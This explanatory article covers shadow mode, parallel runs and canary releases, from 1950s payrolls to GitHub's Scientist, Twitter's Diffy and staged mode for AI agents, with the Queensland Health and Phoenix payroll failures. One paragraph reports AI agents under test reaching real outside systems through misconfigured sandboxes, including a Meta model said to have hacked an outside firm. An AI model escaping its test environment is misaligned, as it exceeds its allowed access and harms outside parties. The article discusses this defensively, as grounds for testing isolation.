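# Shadow mode and parallel runs: testing an automated decision system beside the one it will replace

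## What a shadow run is and what it can show

Shadow mode is a way to test a new decision system on live cases without acting on its decisions. The new system receives the same cases as the person, rule or older program that now handles them, and it records what it would decide. Afterwards the people running the trial compare the two sets of decisions and, where they can, check what happened in each case. Companies did something close to this with their payroll records in the 1950s. Software engineers, carmakers, hospitals and firms that want to use AI agents use versions of it today.

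A shadow run is safe because the new system's decisions are only logged, so a wrong one harms nobody. But nobody can observe the effects those decisions would have had, and the effects are usually why anyone cares whether the system decides well. The central difficulty of the method is judging how well such a trial predicts what the system will do once its decisions take effect.

The *incumbent* is the person, rule or existing program that makes the real decisions during the trial. The *candidate* is the new system being tested.

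### Four ways to try out a candidate

Shadow mode is similar to three other methods, and people often use the names loosely. The four methods differ in which cases the candidate system works on and whose decisions take effect.

| Method | Cases the candidate works on | Whose decisions take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Replay (backtest) | Stored past cases | The incumbent's, some time ago |
| Shadow mode | Live cases, all of them or a sample | The incumbent's |
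| Parallel run | The full live workload for a set period | The incumbent's |
| Canary release | A small share of live cases | The candidate's on that share, the incumbent's on the rest |

Replay takes the least effort, because an engineer can run a year of old cases through the candidate in an afternoon and do it again after every change. Its weakness is that the stored record may lack information the incumbent had at the time, or include information nobody had until later.

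By these definitions, a parallel run is a shadow run over the whole workload. In practice, people tend to say "parallel run" when both systems should produce the same figure, as with a payroll, and "shadow mode" when the two might reasonably differ.

A trial stops being shadow mode once the incumbent can read the candidate's answer before deciding. A clerk who sees a proposed reply may simply accept it, and the clerk's decision then no longer shows what would have happened without the candidate. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a position paper on AI agents in small and medium-sized companies, separates the two arrangements. (An AI agent is a program that plans and takes several steps towards a goal, using tools such as e-mail or a company database.) The paper's plan for a first agent puts shadow mode in days 46 to 70. The agent handles live standard cases only afterwards,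 in days 71 to 85, with a person approving them. The plan also allows the shadow agent to work on "real or realistic cases". Realistic cases are useful, but a trial on made-up cases is a simulation and loses the main advantage of working live.

Engineers usually combine the methods in order of rising risk. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on systems that learn by trial and reward, gives a typical sequence for safety-critical control. It starts with tests on scenarios held back from training, followed by stress tests in a simulator, replay in a digital twin (a software model of the real installation), and shadow mode beside the working controller. A limited canary release with guardrails follows, and is the first step at which the candidate changes anything outside the test. Full deployment waits until engineers have tested monitoring and rollback (returning to the old controller).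 The book treats shadow mode as passive and contrasts it with A/B testing, in which a fraction of users use the new system so that engineers can compare results.

### From bookkeeping to AI agents

Companies were doing shadow runs before the practice had that name. When they moved payrolls and accounts from clerks and punched cards to computers, some kept the old method going while they checked the new one. *Finance* (Pontius, 1956), a talk at a General Electric computer symposium, describes an early case. General Electric was by then using computers to handle the pay of nearly 70,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce. For the first quarter of 1956, it submitted its social security reports to the US government both on magnetic tape and on the usual paper forms. The two versions showed no discrepancies, and the company was waiting only for the Internal Revenue Service's approval to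 drop the paper forms.

J. Lyons & Co., a British tea-shop and bakery company that built its own business computer, LEO, limited its risk by using the computer to pay only 10,000 of its roughly 30,000 employees until it had a second machine to fall back on. Sources differ on the dates. *The Legacy of LEO* (Mason, 2004) puts a pilot payroll for a few bakeries in July 1953 and full operation in February 1954, while Our Computer Heritage's *LEO I delivery list* (2024) puts a successful trial on 1 January 1953 and the regular job by December. In today's terms, this approach is closer to a canary release than to a parallel run, although a third of the workforce is a large share for a canary release.

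Banks later used parallel running too. In *The First UK Branch Banking Automation*, Wallace recalls it at a branch in Southgate in the early 1960s, during an experiment with the British-made Ferranti Pegasus computer. Later that decade, IBM's user's guide for its small 1130 computer listed parallel operation as one of three common ways to change over to a new system. Staff enter the same transactions into both systems and compare the control totals, usually for a short period, until a responsible executive is satisfied that the new results are accurate. The other two ways were pilot operation, which also runs both systems but only for one or a few departments, and a one-time cutover on a fixed date.

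Much of IBM's advice still applies. It told customers to choose a period with a wide variety of transactions, whatever the volume, because the aim was to exercise as many parts of the new system as possible. It warned that the old and new procedures might differ too much for their totals to be compared. It also warned that running two systems doubled the chances for error, so the schedule had to leave time for tracking errors down and "deciding which system, if either, was right". A mismatch alone doesn't show which system is wrong, and both may be. The duplicate work was expensive enough that IBM's brochure for System/360, the computer range it announced in 1964, offered customers plans for keeping the costs of parallel operation down.

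The idea later spread to other kinds of work. Operators of large websites began copying live requests to a new version of a service and discarding its replies. Tesla used the phrase "shadow mode" for driving software that ran while a person drove. Hospitals use the term "silent trial" for a test in which a model scores real patients but their clinicians do not see the scores. A payroll has one right figure, so a mismatch means that somebody has made a mistake. But a driver and a driving program, or a doctor and a diagnostic model, can differ without either being plainly wrong, so comparing totals is no longer enough.

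With AI agents, a shadow run also has to catch a wider range of faults. Koch and Wellbrock call it the most important discipline in their plan and list what it should reveal: missing data, types of fabricated answers, fragile connections between systems, needless escalations to staff, and prompt injection, which is text hidden in an input that diverts the agent from its task. They also include the hidden work employees do in correcting the agent. Nobody has to correct an answer that isn't used, so to measure this work in shadow mode a firm would need reviewers to make the corrections and time them. Koch and Wellbrock base the list on reasoning and offer no field study to support it. An engineer can find most of these faults by watching how the candidate handles live inputs, regardless of how the case turns out.

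### When the result carries over

It is easier to find a candidate system's faults with a shadow run than to predict how well the system will do once its decisions take effect. Three conditions must hold for good results in the trial to predict good results in live use.

1. The candidate receives the same inputs in the trial as it will receive live.
2. Someone can find out the outcome of the candidate's choice, including in cases where the incumbent chose otherwise.
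3. Carrying out the candidate's choice would not change later inputs or other people's behaviour.

Payroll meets all three conditions. The timesheets are the same whichever program reads them, the contract determines the correct pay, and a correct payslip does not change next week's hours. Mason notes that anyone paid the wrong amount complains at once, which provides a further check on the outcome. Lending fails the condition on outcomes, because a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. Driving fails the condition on later inputs, because braking earlier changes what the car encounters a second later. Trading also fails that condition, because an order that reaches the market can move the price, and other traders react to it.

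Each condition can hold in part. A bank, for example, learns about the applicants it accepted, and a very small order may leave the price almost unchanged. A shadow run can therefore still be useful when a condition fails, but the part of the result that depends on that condition needs support from other evidence.

Shadow mode is best placed to meet the condition on inputs, and one study has measured some of what live inputs add. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) examines how to upgrade the components of AI systems, using embodied agents (such as robots) as its case study. It compared a sandbox (an isolated test environment) with shadow deployment. A meaningful fraction of the upgrades that looked acceptable in the sandbox misbehaved in shadow mode. In each repetition of the experiment, the shadow stage caught 8 cases of unstable retrying and 17 cases of an upgraded component drifting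 from its policy, all of which the sandbox had missed. The sandbox caught some other policy drift but no retry faults. The study's explanation is that a component can behave differently when it meets live inputs, events that arrive at irregular times and a fuller task context. The counts depend on one experimental set-up and would be a poor guide to fault rates elsewhere, but the explanation is not specific to robots, because timing faults need real timing to appear.

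A live trial may not meet the condition, though, because the candidate works from a copy of each case. The copy can arrive late or with fields missing, and it can leave out information the incumbent got by other means.

### An invented example: the refund desk

An invented example can show what a shadow log contains. Staff at a shop's refund desk decide 500 requests a day, and management is considering having a program decide them instead. The shop runs the program in shadow mode for twenty working days, which covers 10,000 requests.

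| | Staff approve | Staff refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate approves | 7,700 | 800 | 8,500 |
| Candidate refuses | 300 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The *agreement rate*, the share of cases in which the candidate and the incumbent make the same decision, is (7,700 + 1,200) / 10,000, or 89%. The staff approve 80% of requests and the candidate would approve 85%. They disagree on an average of 55 requests a day, and the candidate would approve 40 of those while the staff deny them.

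Let x be a case, here one refund request. The incumbent's decision on x is I(x) and the candidate's is C(x), each either "approve" or "refuse". Y(x, approve) is the outcome if the desk pays, and Y(x, refuse) is the outcome if it does not. The outcome might be a sum of money that accounts for the refund, any fraud, and whether the customer comes back. Each case has both possible outcomes, but only one happens. The *realised outcome* is Y(x, I(x)), which follows from the decision the staff carried out. The other is the *counterfactual outcome*, which the shop does not observe.

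What the shop wants to know is how much better or worse it would have done with the candidate in charge:

gain = average over all cases of [ Y(x, C(x)) − Y(x, I(x)) ]

Wherever the two decisions agree, the terms in the bracket are identical and cancel. That removes 8,900 of the 10,000 requests. The whole gain or loss comes from the remaining 1,100:

gain = (1 / 10,000) × { sum over the 800 of [ Y(x, approve) − Y(x, refuse) ] + sum over the 300 of [ Y(x, refuse) − Y(x, approve) ] }

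For each of those 1,100 requests, the log can record the outcome of at most one of the two decisions. The shop paid the 300 that only the staff approved, so it may find out later that a claim was false, but it cannot observe whether the customer would have accepted a refusal or taken their business elsewhere. The staff refused the 800 that only the candidate approved, and the shop will seldom learn whether those claims were honest. The table and its 89% agreement rate would be the same whether the candidate had approved 800 honest customers whom the staff wrongly turned away or 800 false claims.

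Writing Y(x, approve) as one fixed quantity also assumes that the outcome of a request depends only on the decision about that request. If customers notice that the desk has become easier to satisfy, more of them may send in doubtful claims, and next month's requests will not resemble the 10,000 in the log. The terms in the formula still cancel for the logged requests, but the result applies only to the month they came from.

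The program and the staff may not have the same information x about a case. A member of staff might have telephoned the customer, or looked at a photograph of the broken item that never reached the program. Some of the 1,100 disagreements would then reflect this difference in information. More of the disagreements would disappear if the program had the photograph too, but the shop can arrange that only if it knows exactly what its staff have in front of them when they decide.

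## Copying live cases to a system that must not act

Before the refund desk can compare anything, an engineer has to send a copy of each live request to the candidate and make sure that nothing the candidate does reaches a customer. The route the copies take is called the copy path, and building it takes five steps.

1. Duplicate the request at a point where it already holds everything the incumbent will use, and give both copies the same identifier.
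2. Send the copy to the candidate off the main path, so that the incumbent does not wait for it.
3. Keep the candidate's reply away from the customer, and either discard it or log it.
4. Use the identifier to match the candidate's result with the incumbent's.
5. Compare each pair and store the differences.

An engineer who only wants to know whether the candidate can handle the workload can discard its replies and stop after step 3. Judging the candidate's decisions takes all five steps.

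### Copying requests in a proxy

Website operators often use *traffic mirroring*, which copies live requests in a proxy, a program that passes requests from users to servers. Engineers can turn on mirroring without changing the code of either version, by adding a few lines of configuration to Envoy, an open-source proxy, or Istio, a system that uses Envoy to manage traffic between a company's services.

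Envoy's *Route mirroring policies* gives an example in which each request for a certain address goes to both a main service and a mirror service. Only the main service's reply goes back to the user, so a slow or broken mirror does not affect what the user receives. Istio's *Mirroring* describes a similar set-up, in which version 1 of a service handles all the traffic and version 2 gets a copy. The engineer can reduce the share of requests that Istio copies. In both cases the proxy adds "-shadow" to the host name on each copy, so copies are easy to recognise in a log.

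Istio describes its mirrored requests as "fire and forget", meaning that the proxy sends the copy and ignores the reply. Mirroring therefore covers the first three steps but not the last two. It shows whether the candidate crashes and how fast it runs. To compare decisions, the engineer must also have the candidate log its replies, and must write code to match them with the incumbent's.

The copy may also differ slightly from the original. In Istio's demonstration, both versions ran the same program, which replies with a list of the headers it received (the lines of information that accompany a web request). For the same request, the access log shows a reply of 321 bytes from version 1 and 361 bytes from version 2, probably because mirroring alters the headers. A byte-for-byte comparison of those replies would have counted a mismatch even though the programs were identical.

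A proxy can copy only what passes through it. This is usually enough when the incumbent is another program, but at the refund desk the proxy would miss the staff's telephone calls.

### Facebook's dark launch

A new product has no incumbent, so there is nothing to compare it with, but its engineers can still test it under live load. Facebook (2008) did this with Chat, which was about to go from no users to 70 million almost overnight. The hardest part was keeping each user informed about which friends were online. The simplest design sends a notice to every friend whenever somebody comes or goes, so the number of notices per second is

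average number of friends × people online × how often each person comes or goes per second

Suppose 3 million people are online, each has 200 friends, and each comes online or goes offline once every ten minutes. That makes 5,000 changes a second, and notifying every friend of each change takes a million notices a second. Facebook, whose users had hundreds of friends on average, rejected this design as untenable.

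To test the design it chose, the company ran what it called a dark launch. Ordinary Facebook pages opened connections to the chat servers, asked which friends were online and simulated sending messages, without showing anything on the screen. Letuchy's *Erlang at Facebook* dates the start of the dark launch to February 2008 and reports that the servers held up. The first real message went out on 6 April, and every user had Chat by 23 April.

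The test used real connections and friend lists, but Facebook had to guess at the messages because users couldn't see the feature yet. A wrong guess mattered less because Facebook considered sending messages less demanding than tracking who was online. The test also covered only the load of those weeks. Ten months after the launch, with more than 175 million active users on the site, Facebook (2009) still described keeping pace with growth as a challenge.

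### Comparing two versions inside one program

Engineers often want to replace one part of a program and leave the rest alone. GitHub's *Scientist* (2016) is a library for the Ruby programming language that makes the copy inside the program. GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, needed it when it rewrote the code that controls who has access to which project. An engineer wraps the old code and the new code together in an "experiment". Each time the program reaches that point, Scientist does the following:

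- It runs both versions in random order, because running first or second can affect the result or the speed.
- It records each version's result, running time and any error.
- It compares the two results and logs any difference.
- It returns the old version's result to the rest of the program, even if the new version crashed.

If both versions fail with the same error, Scientist counts a match. GitHub argues for comparing them on live data because old bugs leave odd records behind. Users come to rely on how the software handles those records, and test writers are unlikely to think of them.

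Matching the two results is easy here because they are in the same place. But the two versions run one after the other, so the user waits for both. GitHub therefore advises engineers to introduce experiments slowly and to end them once they are confident enough in the result.

GitHub's *Move Fast and Fix Things* reports the counts from one such trial. The company was replacing the code that runs when somebody presses the Merge button, which combines two sets of changes to a project. The trial began with 1% of requests. Most mismatches came from merges where the old code timed out and the new code finished, and the engineers set those aside. The rest occurred because each version recorded its own timestamp, so the results could differ when a merge took more than a second. These mismatches disappeared once the engineers gave both versions the same timestamp.

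They then increased the share of requests. For four days they ran the experiment overnight, and each morning they had a list of merges on which the two versions differed or the new one took more than five seconds. They fixed the causes, deployed again and repeated the process. The trial ended with 24 hours at 100% of requests, with no mismatches or slow cases. In total, Scientist compared tens of millions of merges.

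Some of the faults were in the new code, which lacked a step for finding where two sets of changes had diverged. Two were in the old code and had gone unnoticed for years. In one of them, a merge with 768 conflicts went through as if it had none. The old code reported the number of conflicts through a channel that keeps only the remainder after division by 256, which for 768 is zero. The tens of millions of matches are strong evidence because a merge normally has one right result, and the old code had been producing it in nearly every case.

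When GitHub later replaced the code for a related operation, rebasing, it first ran test rebases on every open set of proposed changes in its own main project and compared the results (GitHub, 2023). It then ran a live experiment with Scientist.

### Subtracting ordinary noise

Fixing timestamps by hand works for one function, but a large service's reply may contain dozens of values that change from one run to the next. Twitter's *Diffy* (2015) is an open-source tool that measures this noise. It sends each request to three running copies of the service: the *candidate*, which runs the new code, and the *primary* and *secondary*, which both run the old code. Any difference between the primary and the secondary must therefore be noise.

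Diffy measures noise over all requests, because checking one request at a time raises too many false alarms. In Twitter's example, a reply contains a random true-or-false value. The primary and the secondary agree on it half the time, and in half of those cases the candidate differs from them, so a request-by-request check would raise a false alarm on 25% of requests. Diffy counts how often the candidate and the secondary each disagree with the primary, and ignores the difference if the two rates are about the same.

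Suppose an online shop sends 10,000 requests through the three copies, and the replies contain three fields. (The figures are invented.)

| Field | Candidate differs from primary | Secondary differs from primary | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the reply | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Featured product, one of two at random | 5,030 | 4,980 | 50 |
| Delivery fee | 140 | 10 | 130 |

Comparing the new system directly with the old would have flagged all 10,000 replies, because the times always differ. After subtraction, the delivery fee stands out. The candidate's fee differs from the primary's on 1.4% of requests, and the secondary's differs from the primary's on 0.1%, so about 1.3% of requests probably have a real difference in the fee. The excess of 50 for the featured product is within what chance typically produces. The number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses typically strays from its average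 by about 50, and the gap between two such counts strays by about 70. An excess of 50 in the delivery fee would be worth investigating, because that field has so little noise.

Subtraction can miss bugs in noisy fields. If the candidate always printed the wrong date in the first field, the excess would still be zero. If a bug made it feature the same product every time, its output would still differ from a random choice between two products half the time, as the secondary's does. An engineer has to check such fields another way, for instance by counting how often each product appears.

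The alternative is to remove the noise before comparing. Fernandez-Ivern, an engineer at Netflix, argues for "zero-noise diffs", using a comparison system that controls for non-idempotent dependencies. (An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.) One way to do this is to record the responses the incumbent receives from other services and give the candidate the same ones. This takes more work than running a third copy, and it fails when the candidate makes a request that the incumbent never made.

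Programs that write text need a looser comparison, because two good replies to a customer will rarely use the same words. *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks*, part of Amazon Web Services' guidance on AI agents, makes shadow tests the top layer of testing and recommends checking whether outputs mean the same thing instead of looking for an exact match. This replaces a mechanical comparison with a judgement, which can be wrong.

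### What to copy, when, and at what cost

An engineer can copy every request or only a sample. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and a fault affects one in 100,000. Copying everything would turn up about ten examples a day, while copying 1% would turn up about one every ten days. GitHub's approach of starting at 1% and ending at 100% makes sense because common faults appear early, while few requests are being copied, and rare ones appear sooner at full volume. A sample also has to keep related requests together. If the candidate's decision depends on what a customer said earlier, a random 1% of messages would contain only fragments of conversations, so it is better to sample 1% of customers.

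The candidate can work on its copy immediately or later. Running it overnight uses idle computers, but the data may have changed by then. If the refund program looks up an order at midnight, the record may already show that a member of staff paid the refund that morning, so the program can see the decision it is supposed to make. The engineer can prevent this by saving the record as it was at the time of the decision and giving the program that version. The candidate's answers should also be saved at the time. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to giving AI agents more freedom in steps, requires saving each prediction when the agent makes it instead of reconstructing it from logs afterwards.

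If the refund desk needs an answer within two seconds and the candidate takes ten, the candidate has failed on that request even if its answer was right. Leaving such cases out makes the candidate look better than it is, because the slow cases are often the hard ones. Engineers should log a timeout as a separate kind of result and keep the late answer, so that they can tell slowness from bad judgement. They should also count the requests on both sides, because a fire-and-forget copy can go missing without anyone noticing. When the incumbent times out, as GitHub's old merge code did, there is nothing to compare the candidate's answer with. Setting those cases aside leaves the candidate's answers unchecked, so somebody may need to examine a few by hand.

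Copied requests contain whatever the customer sent, such as names, addresses and complaints about a medical product. Copying puts this information in a second system and often in a second set of logs, and it may go to an outside company if the candidate runs on that company's model. Masking personal details reduces the privacy risk but may remove something the candidate needs, which makes the trial less like live use. Another option is to store less. For example, the sample mismatch record that GitHub published contains the two results, a project number and a user number, but none of the project's contents. An engineer with permission can look up the rest if it has not changed since.

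Running two systems also costs more than running one. Diffy needs three copies of the service, and AWS notes that shadow testing an AI agent means paying to run the model twice. The extra load can also slow down the incumbent if both versions query the same database, even though the proxy never waits for the candidate's reply. Envoy fully protects the main service only if the mirror shares nothing with it. Cortex's *Requests mirroring to secondary cluster* describes a setup closer to this, in which the copies go to a separate cluster (a group of computers working as one system).

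### How a candidate acts by accident

Discarding the candidate's reply does not undo what the candidate did while producing it. If a copied request instructs the system to pay a refund and the candidate runs the ordinary payment code, the customer gets paid twice. Similar accidents can happen through anything the candidate shares with the incumbent or the outside world.

| Shared resource | What can go wrong | Protection |
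|---|---|---|
| Database | The candidate writes a second payment or overwrites a record | An account that can only read, or a separate copy of the database |
| Cache (a store of recent answers) | The candidate clears or replaces an answer that the incumbent then uses | A separate cache |
| E-mail and notifications | The customer receives a second message, perhaps with a different decision | A mail server that stores messages and never delivers them |
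| Outside service | The candidate uses up a daily quota or a one-time code that the incumbent needs | Saved replies, or a test account with the provider |

GitHub calls it "dangerous and incorrect" to let a candidate write to the incumbent's database or clear its cache, and says it uses Scientist only for operations that read data. Some operations that seem only to read data also change it. For example, when a lender makes a formal credit check, the credit bureau records it on the applicant's file, where other lenders can see it. A candidate system that repeated the check would add a second record, which could count against the applicant.

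GitHub's merge trial came close to breaking the rule that the candidate must not act. In the code the company published, the candidate creates a new commit (a saved version of the project), which is a write. But that code does not make any branch point to the new commit, so users would still see the old code's result. A write can be harmless when nothing refers to what it creates, but an engineer has to confirm this for each case.

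Permissions give stronger protection than instructions in the code. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub (2026) released as a public preview in June, lets AI agents do routine work on software projects with read-only access by default. Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification*, an agent records each proposed change in a file, and a separate program with write permission checks the proposal and carries it out. To run the agent without consequences, GitHub only has to stop that program from carrying out the changes.

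In GitHub's staged mode, a workflow runs in full but shows a preview of each proposed change, such as the title and text of a new bug report, instead of making it. The weak point is the custom steps that users add, which must check for staged mode themselves. GitHub's *Staged Mode* gives an example of a step that checks a flag and sends a real notification to a chat channel if staged mode is off. If whoever writes such a step forgets the check, the notification goes out during the trial. Running the step under an account without permission to send notifications would prevent this.

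### Skipping a write or making it somewhere safe

A test that skips writes shows what the candidate would have done but not whether the writes would have worked. The program at the refund desk might choose the right refunds but pay some of them twice, because it retries whenever the payment system is slow to respond. Nobody would see this fault with payments switched off.

GitHub therefore distinguishes staged mode, which is what most people mean by shadow mode, from what it calls shadow evaluation. In shadow evaluation, the agent makes real changes to a target outside production, such as a spare project. Staged mode is usually enough when the main worry is the quality of the agent's decisions. GitHub recommends shadow evaluation when engineers need to test permissions, simultaneous runs, duplicate removal or changes across several projects, or to inspect the state the agent leaves behind.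 It suggests starting with reports only, then using staged mode, then shadow evaluation if the write path needs testing, and finally making real changes in production.

Somebody has to build the spare target, and it has to resemble the real system closely enough to produce the same errors. GitHub advises keeping it small and disposable, with the production system as the only source of truth, so that nobody starts to depend on the test copy. A spare target can also let an agent continue a task for longer. Without one, the agent's first action never happens, so it takes its next step in a situation that would not arise in live use.

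The target is safe only if the candidate cannot reach anything beyond it. In 2026 several AI developers acknowledged that agents under test had reached real outside systems because of misconfigured test environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this for its own models, and Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* reports a statement by Meta. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Before the first live case arrives, an engineer can test the isolation of a copy path by having the candidate's account attempt a harmless write to the real database and a harmless connection to an outside address, and confirming that both fail.

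## Reconciling two systems that should give the same answer: banks and payrolls

Payrolls and bank ledgers are the easiest systems to test in a parallel run, because each case has one right figure. Most of the effort goes into finding out which system is right when the two disagree, and organisations tend to cut that work when a launch date approaches.

### Comparing every payslip

The procedure for a payroll has six steps.

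1. Freeze the inputs. Save the timesheets, staff records, pay rates and tax tables as they stood at one cut-off time, and give both systems that copy.
2. Run both systems through a complete pay cycle, from loading the timesheets to producing the payment file.
3. Match the results by employee number, and list anyone whom only one system paid.
4. Compare each pair of payslips line by line, including each allowance and deduction as well as the net pay.
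5. Find the cause of each difference. It will be an error in the old system, an error in the new one, a difference in timing or a difference in rounding.
6. Fix the errors, run the same frozen inputs again, and go on to the next cycle.

A common cut-off can be hard to arrange. Queensland Health, the public health service of an Australian state, paid about 78,000 people every second Wednesday for work up to the previous Sunday at midnight. According to the Queensland Audit Office's *Information systems governance and control* (2010), staff held extra pay runs on Monday and Tuesday mornings to deal with late shift changes. Those runs changed the amount paid into the bank but not Sunday's payslip. Anyone who compared one system's Sunday figure with the other's Wednesday payment would have counted every late change as a difference between the systems.

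A bank follows the same steps with account balances. Engineers load the opening balances into the candidate, post the same payments to both systems and compare the closing balances. An account that misses a £5 fee on Monday will still be £5 out on Friday, so they should also compare each day's movements to avoid counting one fault five times.

### A payroll of 50,000

Suppose an employer pays 50,000 people a month, and the two systems differ on 200 payslips, or 0.4%. (The figures are invented.)

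| Cause | Payslips | Net difference (candidate minus incumbent) | Total size of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding, by a penny either way | 90 | +£0.10 | £0.90 |
| Timing: changes that only one system received before its cut-off | 50 | +£1,200.00 | £6,000.00 |
| Old error: the incumbent still pays an expired allowance | 24 | −£960.00 | £960.00 |
| New error: the candidate gets overtime or a night allowance wrong | 36 | −£240.00 | £3,840.00 |
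| Total | 200 | +£0.10 | £10,800.90 |

If d is the difference on one payslip, the third column is the sum of d and the fourth is the sum of |d|, which ignores the sign. Someone who compared only the two payroll totals would see a gap of ten pence and might approve the candidate, although it would pay 36 people the wrong amount. Comparing control totals, as IBM advised in the 1960s, is a good way to find a missing batch of records, but errors in opposite directions cancel in a total.

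The 50 timing differences should all disappear when both systems run again with the same cut-off. Any that remain have another cause. Payroll staff need to check the 24 old errors against the employees' contracts before they stop counting them against the candidate, because it is tempting to call any unexplained difference an old error.

The 36 new errors come from two faults. The candidate overpays 20 part-time workers by £90 each for overtime, and it leaves out a night allowance of £127.50 for 16 others. Two corrections to the program would remove all 36 errors. Without them, the same faults would produce about 430 wrong payslips a year.

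### Tolerances and clean cycles

A tolerance is the largest difference that reviewers will accept without looking for its cause. The tolerance for rounding can be calculated. Suppose the incumbent rounds each of the six lines on a payslip to the nearest penny, while the candidate rounds only the total. Each line can be out by half a penny, so the six lines together can be out by 3p, and rounding the total can add another half penny. Payslips show whole pennies, so rounding can explain a difference of up to 3p, but a difference of 50p has another cause.

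Percentages make poor tolerances for totals, since even 0.1% of a £100 million payroll is £100,000. Reviewers should also check whether the differences they accept all go in the same direction. If a bank's new system always rounds a penny in the bank's favour, the error across 10 million accounts is £100,000.

A cycle is clean when every difference has a known cause, the candidate has no uncorrected errors, and nobody changed the candidate during the cycle. An employer needs at least two clean cycles in a row, because corrections to an earlier period first appear in the second cycle. If programmers then change the candidate's pay rules, the count should start again for the employees affected.

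The dates of a parallel run matter as well as the number of cycles. Six fortnightly pay cycles cover 84 days, which always include at least two month-ends but can miss a quarter-end. With a randomly chosen start date, they have about a 23% chance of including the end of the tax year. At year-end a payroll system closes the year's tax totals, loads new rates and produces annual statements, and a run that misses year-end does not test that code. An employer that cannot wait for year-end can replay the previous one through the candidate and compare the results with the statements it issued, although staff may have corrected the stored records since then.

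General Electric's duplicate social security reports covered a complete reporting period, but they were fairly simple, because such reports mostly add up pay that other programs have already calculated. GitHub's merge trial is a better model of the daily work of reconciliation, because it had a morning list of mismatches to fix.

### Queensland Health: comparing totals

Queensland Health had a much harder payroll to reconcile. Its staff came under 13 industrial awards (legally binding pay agreements), with over 200 allowances and about 24,000 combinations of employee groups and calculation rules. The supplier of the old system, LATTICE, had stopped supporting it in 2008. The replacement combined SAP's payroll software with a rostering program called WorkBrain, and IBM was the main contractor.

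In July 2009 the project team ran a parallel test that compared individual pays for a sample of 10% of employees, drawn from all employee types. In two further tests it compared only average fortnightly totals. After the first stage the two systems still differed by A$1.2 million. The last test, in February 2010, produced a difference of only A$30,000, about 0.014% of the usual fortnightly payroll of A$210 million. But the team had left out casual staff and overtime. After the launch on 14 March 2010, casual staff reported significant problems with their pay and rosters.

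SAP had recommended a full parallel run before launch. The project board refused because the task was too large and complex. By the launch date, the only comparison of individual pays was more than eight months old, and programmers had made many changes to the new system since then.

A 10% sample was useful but could easily miss a rare pay rule. If a rule applies to five people, a random 10% sample has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of including none of them. Sampling by employee type reduces that chance only if the types correspond closely to the pay rules.

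The board had a reason to doubt the value of a full comparison. Over LATTICE's last eight pay cycles, staff had to correct about 20% of pays by hand, so a comparison with its raw output would have flagged thousands of differences that were little help in judging the candidate. Payroll staff could instead have compared the candidate's figures with the corrected pays. The Queensland Audit Office concluded that the project needed at least one more test of individual pays on a sample of employees, which is far less work than a full run.

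*Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry* (Chesterman, 2013) drew on the evidence of an expert witness, David Manfield. He pointed out that the project had decided early on against a full parallel run, and that nobody reconsidered this as defects and workarounds increased. The board had also relaxed its standard, and a standard gives little protection if it can be changed after the results come in. The test plan required the new system to have no defects in the two most serious categories before it left user testing, but the parties changed this to no defects in the most serious category and a plan for managing the rest.

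Jane Stewart, a senior manager at CorpTech, the state's technology agency, considered the first live pay run a success, although staff logged 151 incidents. But that run included no corrections to earlier pay periods. The second did, and overnight processing slowed while errors in transferring data between the rostering and payroll programs built up faster than expected. One clean cycle is therefore too few to test a payroll system. Chesterman found that many staff were unpaid, overpaid or underpaid for a considerable time. CIO reported that in April 2010 about 44,000 pay adjustments were outstanding at the end of each cycle.

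The system was already known to be slow. In tests in late 2008, its Monday run in a pay week took more than ten hours against a target of six. The target left time for corrections to earlier periods, which the test excluded. The state accepted the result anyway. A parallel run can miss this kind of fault if the candidate processes its copy of the data overnight with nobody waiting, so the team has to record the running time and give the candidate the same deadline as the incumbent.

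### Phoenix: a pilot that never ran

Canada's government cancelled its planned comparison of two payroll systems. In 2016 Phoenix, which IBM had adapted from commercial software, replaced the 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 federal employees. The department in charge had planned a pilot in which one department would try Phoenix while the old system went on paying its staff. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the executives running the project cancelled the pilot in June 2015. They did so because Phoenix had major defects, the kind of problem the pilot was meant to find, and rescheduling it would have delayed the launch.

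A parallel run would have exposed much of what was wrong. The auditors checked 111 of the 984 functions Phoenix was supposed to have and found 30 missing, including the processing of retroactive pay, such as the extra money owed to someone who has stood in for a manager. Every such payment would have appeared as a mismatch with the old system. Of the other 81, 20% had failed their tests, and nobody had retested them.

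Less than two weeks before the launch, the consulting company Gartner advised the government to begin with a few departments with simple pay needs and to keep the old system running in parallel. The executives did not consider the advice. They moved 34 departments and agencies to Phoenix in February 2016 and the remaining 67 in April, after cutting the planned gap between the two waves from seven months to two. About 51% of employees had an error in their pay of 19 April 2017. By June 2017, Phoenix's overpayments and underpayments totalled more than C$520 million.

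Whether the government had enough staff for a parallel run is less clear. It had moved the pay work of 46 departments to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, where many of the 460 pay advisers were new to the job. Each could handle about 150 employee files, or 69,000 in all, and the centre already had 92,000. The plan then doubled the number of files and assumed that Phoenix would raise each adviser's load to 400. If these advisers had also had to enter every change into two systems, they would have fallen further behind. Gartner's suggestion of a few simple departments was more practical, particularly as 55 departments had kept their own pay staff. (Controllers who must watch two systems in a control room face a related problem, with less time to catch up.)

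Comparing finished payslips would have revealed the shortage of staff only if the people who were going to do the work had prepared the inputs. If a separate project team enters the data carefully and on time, the payslips may match perfectly and the pay centre may still be unable to handle the work.

The government is now replacing Phoenix with Dayforce, another commercial product. Canadian HR Reporter's *From Phoenix to Dayforce* explains that the Auditor General has found slow progress in simplifying the pay rules. The government and the unions had not agreed on simpler rules, so the department was building custom additions to Dayforce to avoid delay. Each addition is new code whose results payroll staff will have to reconcile with those of Phoenix, which is itself a poor standard for comparison. If Phoenix has paid somebody wrongly for years, a matching payslip from Dayforce is also wrong,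 and staff will have to work out the correct pay from the person's contract and job history.

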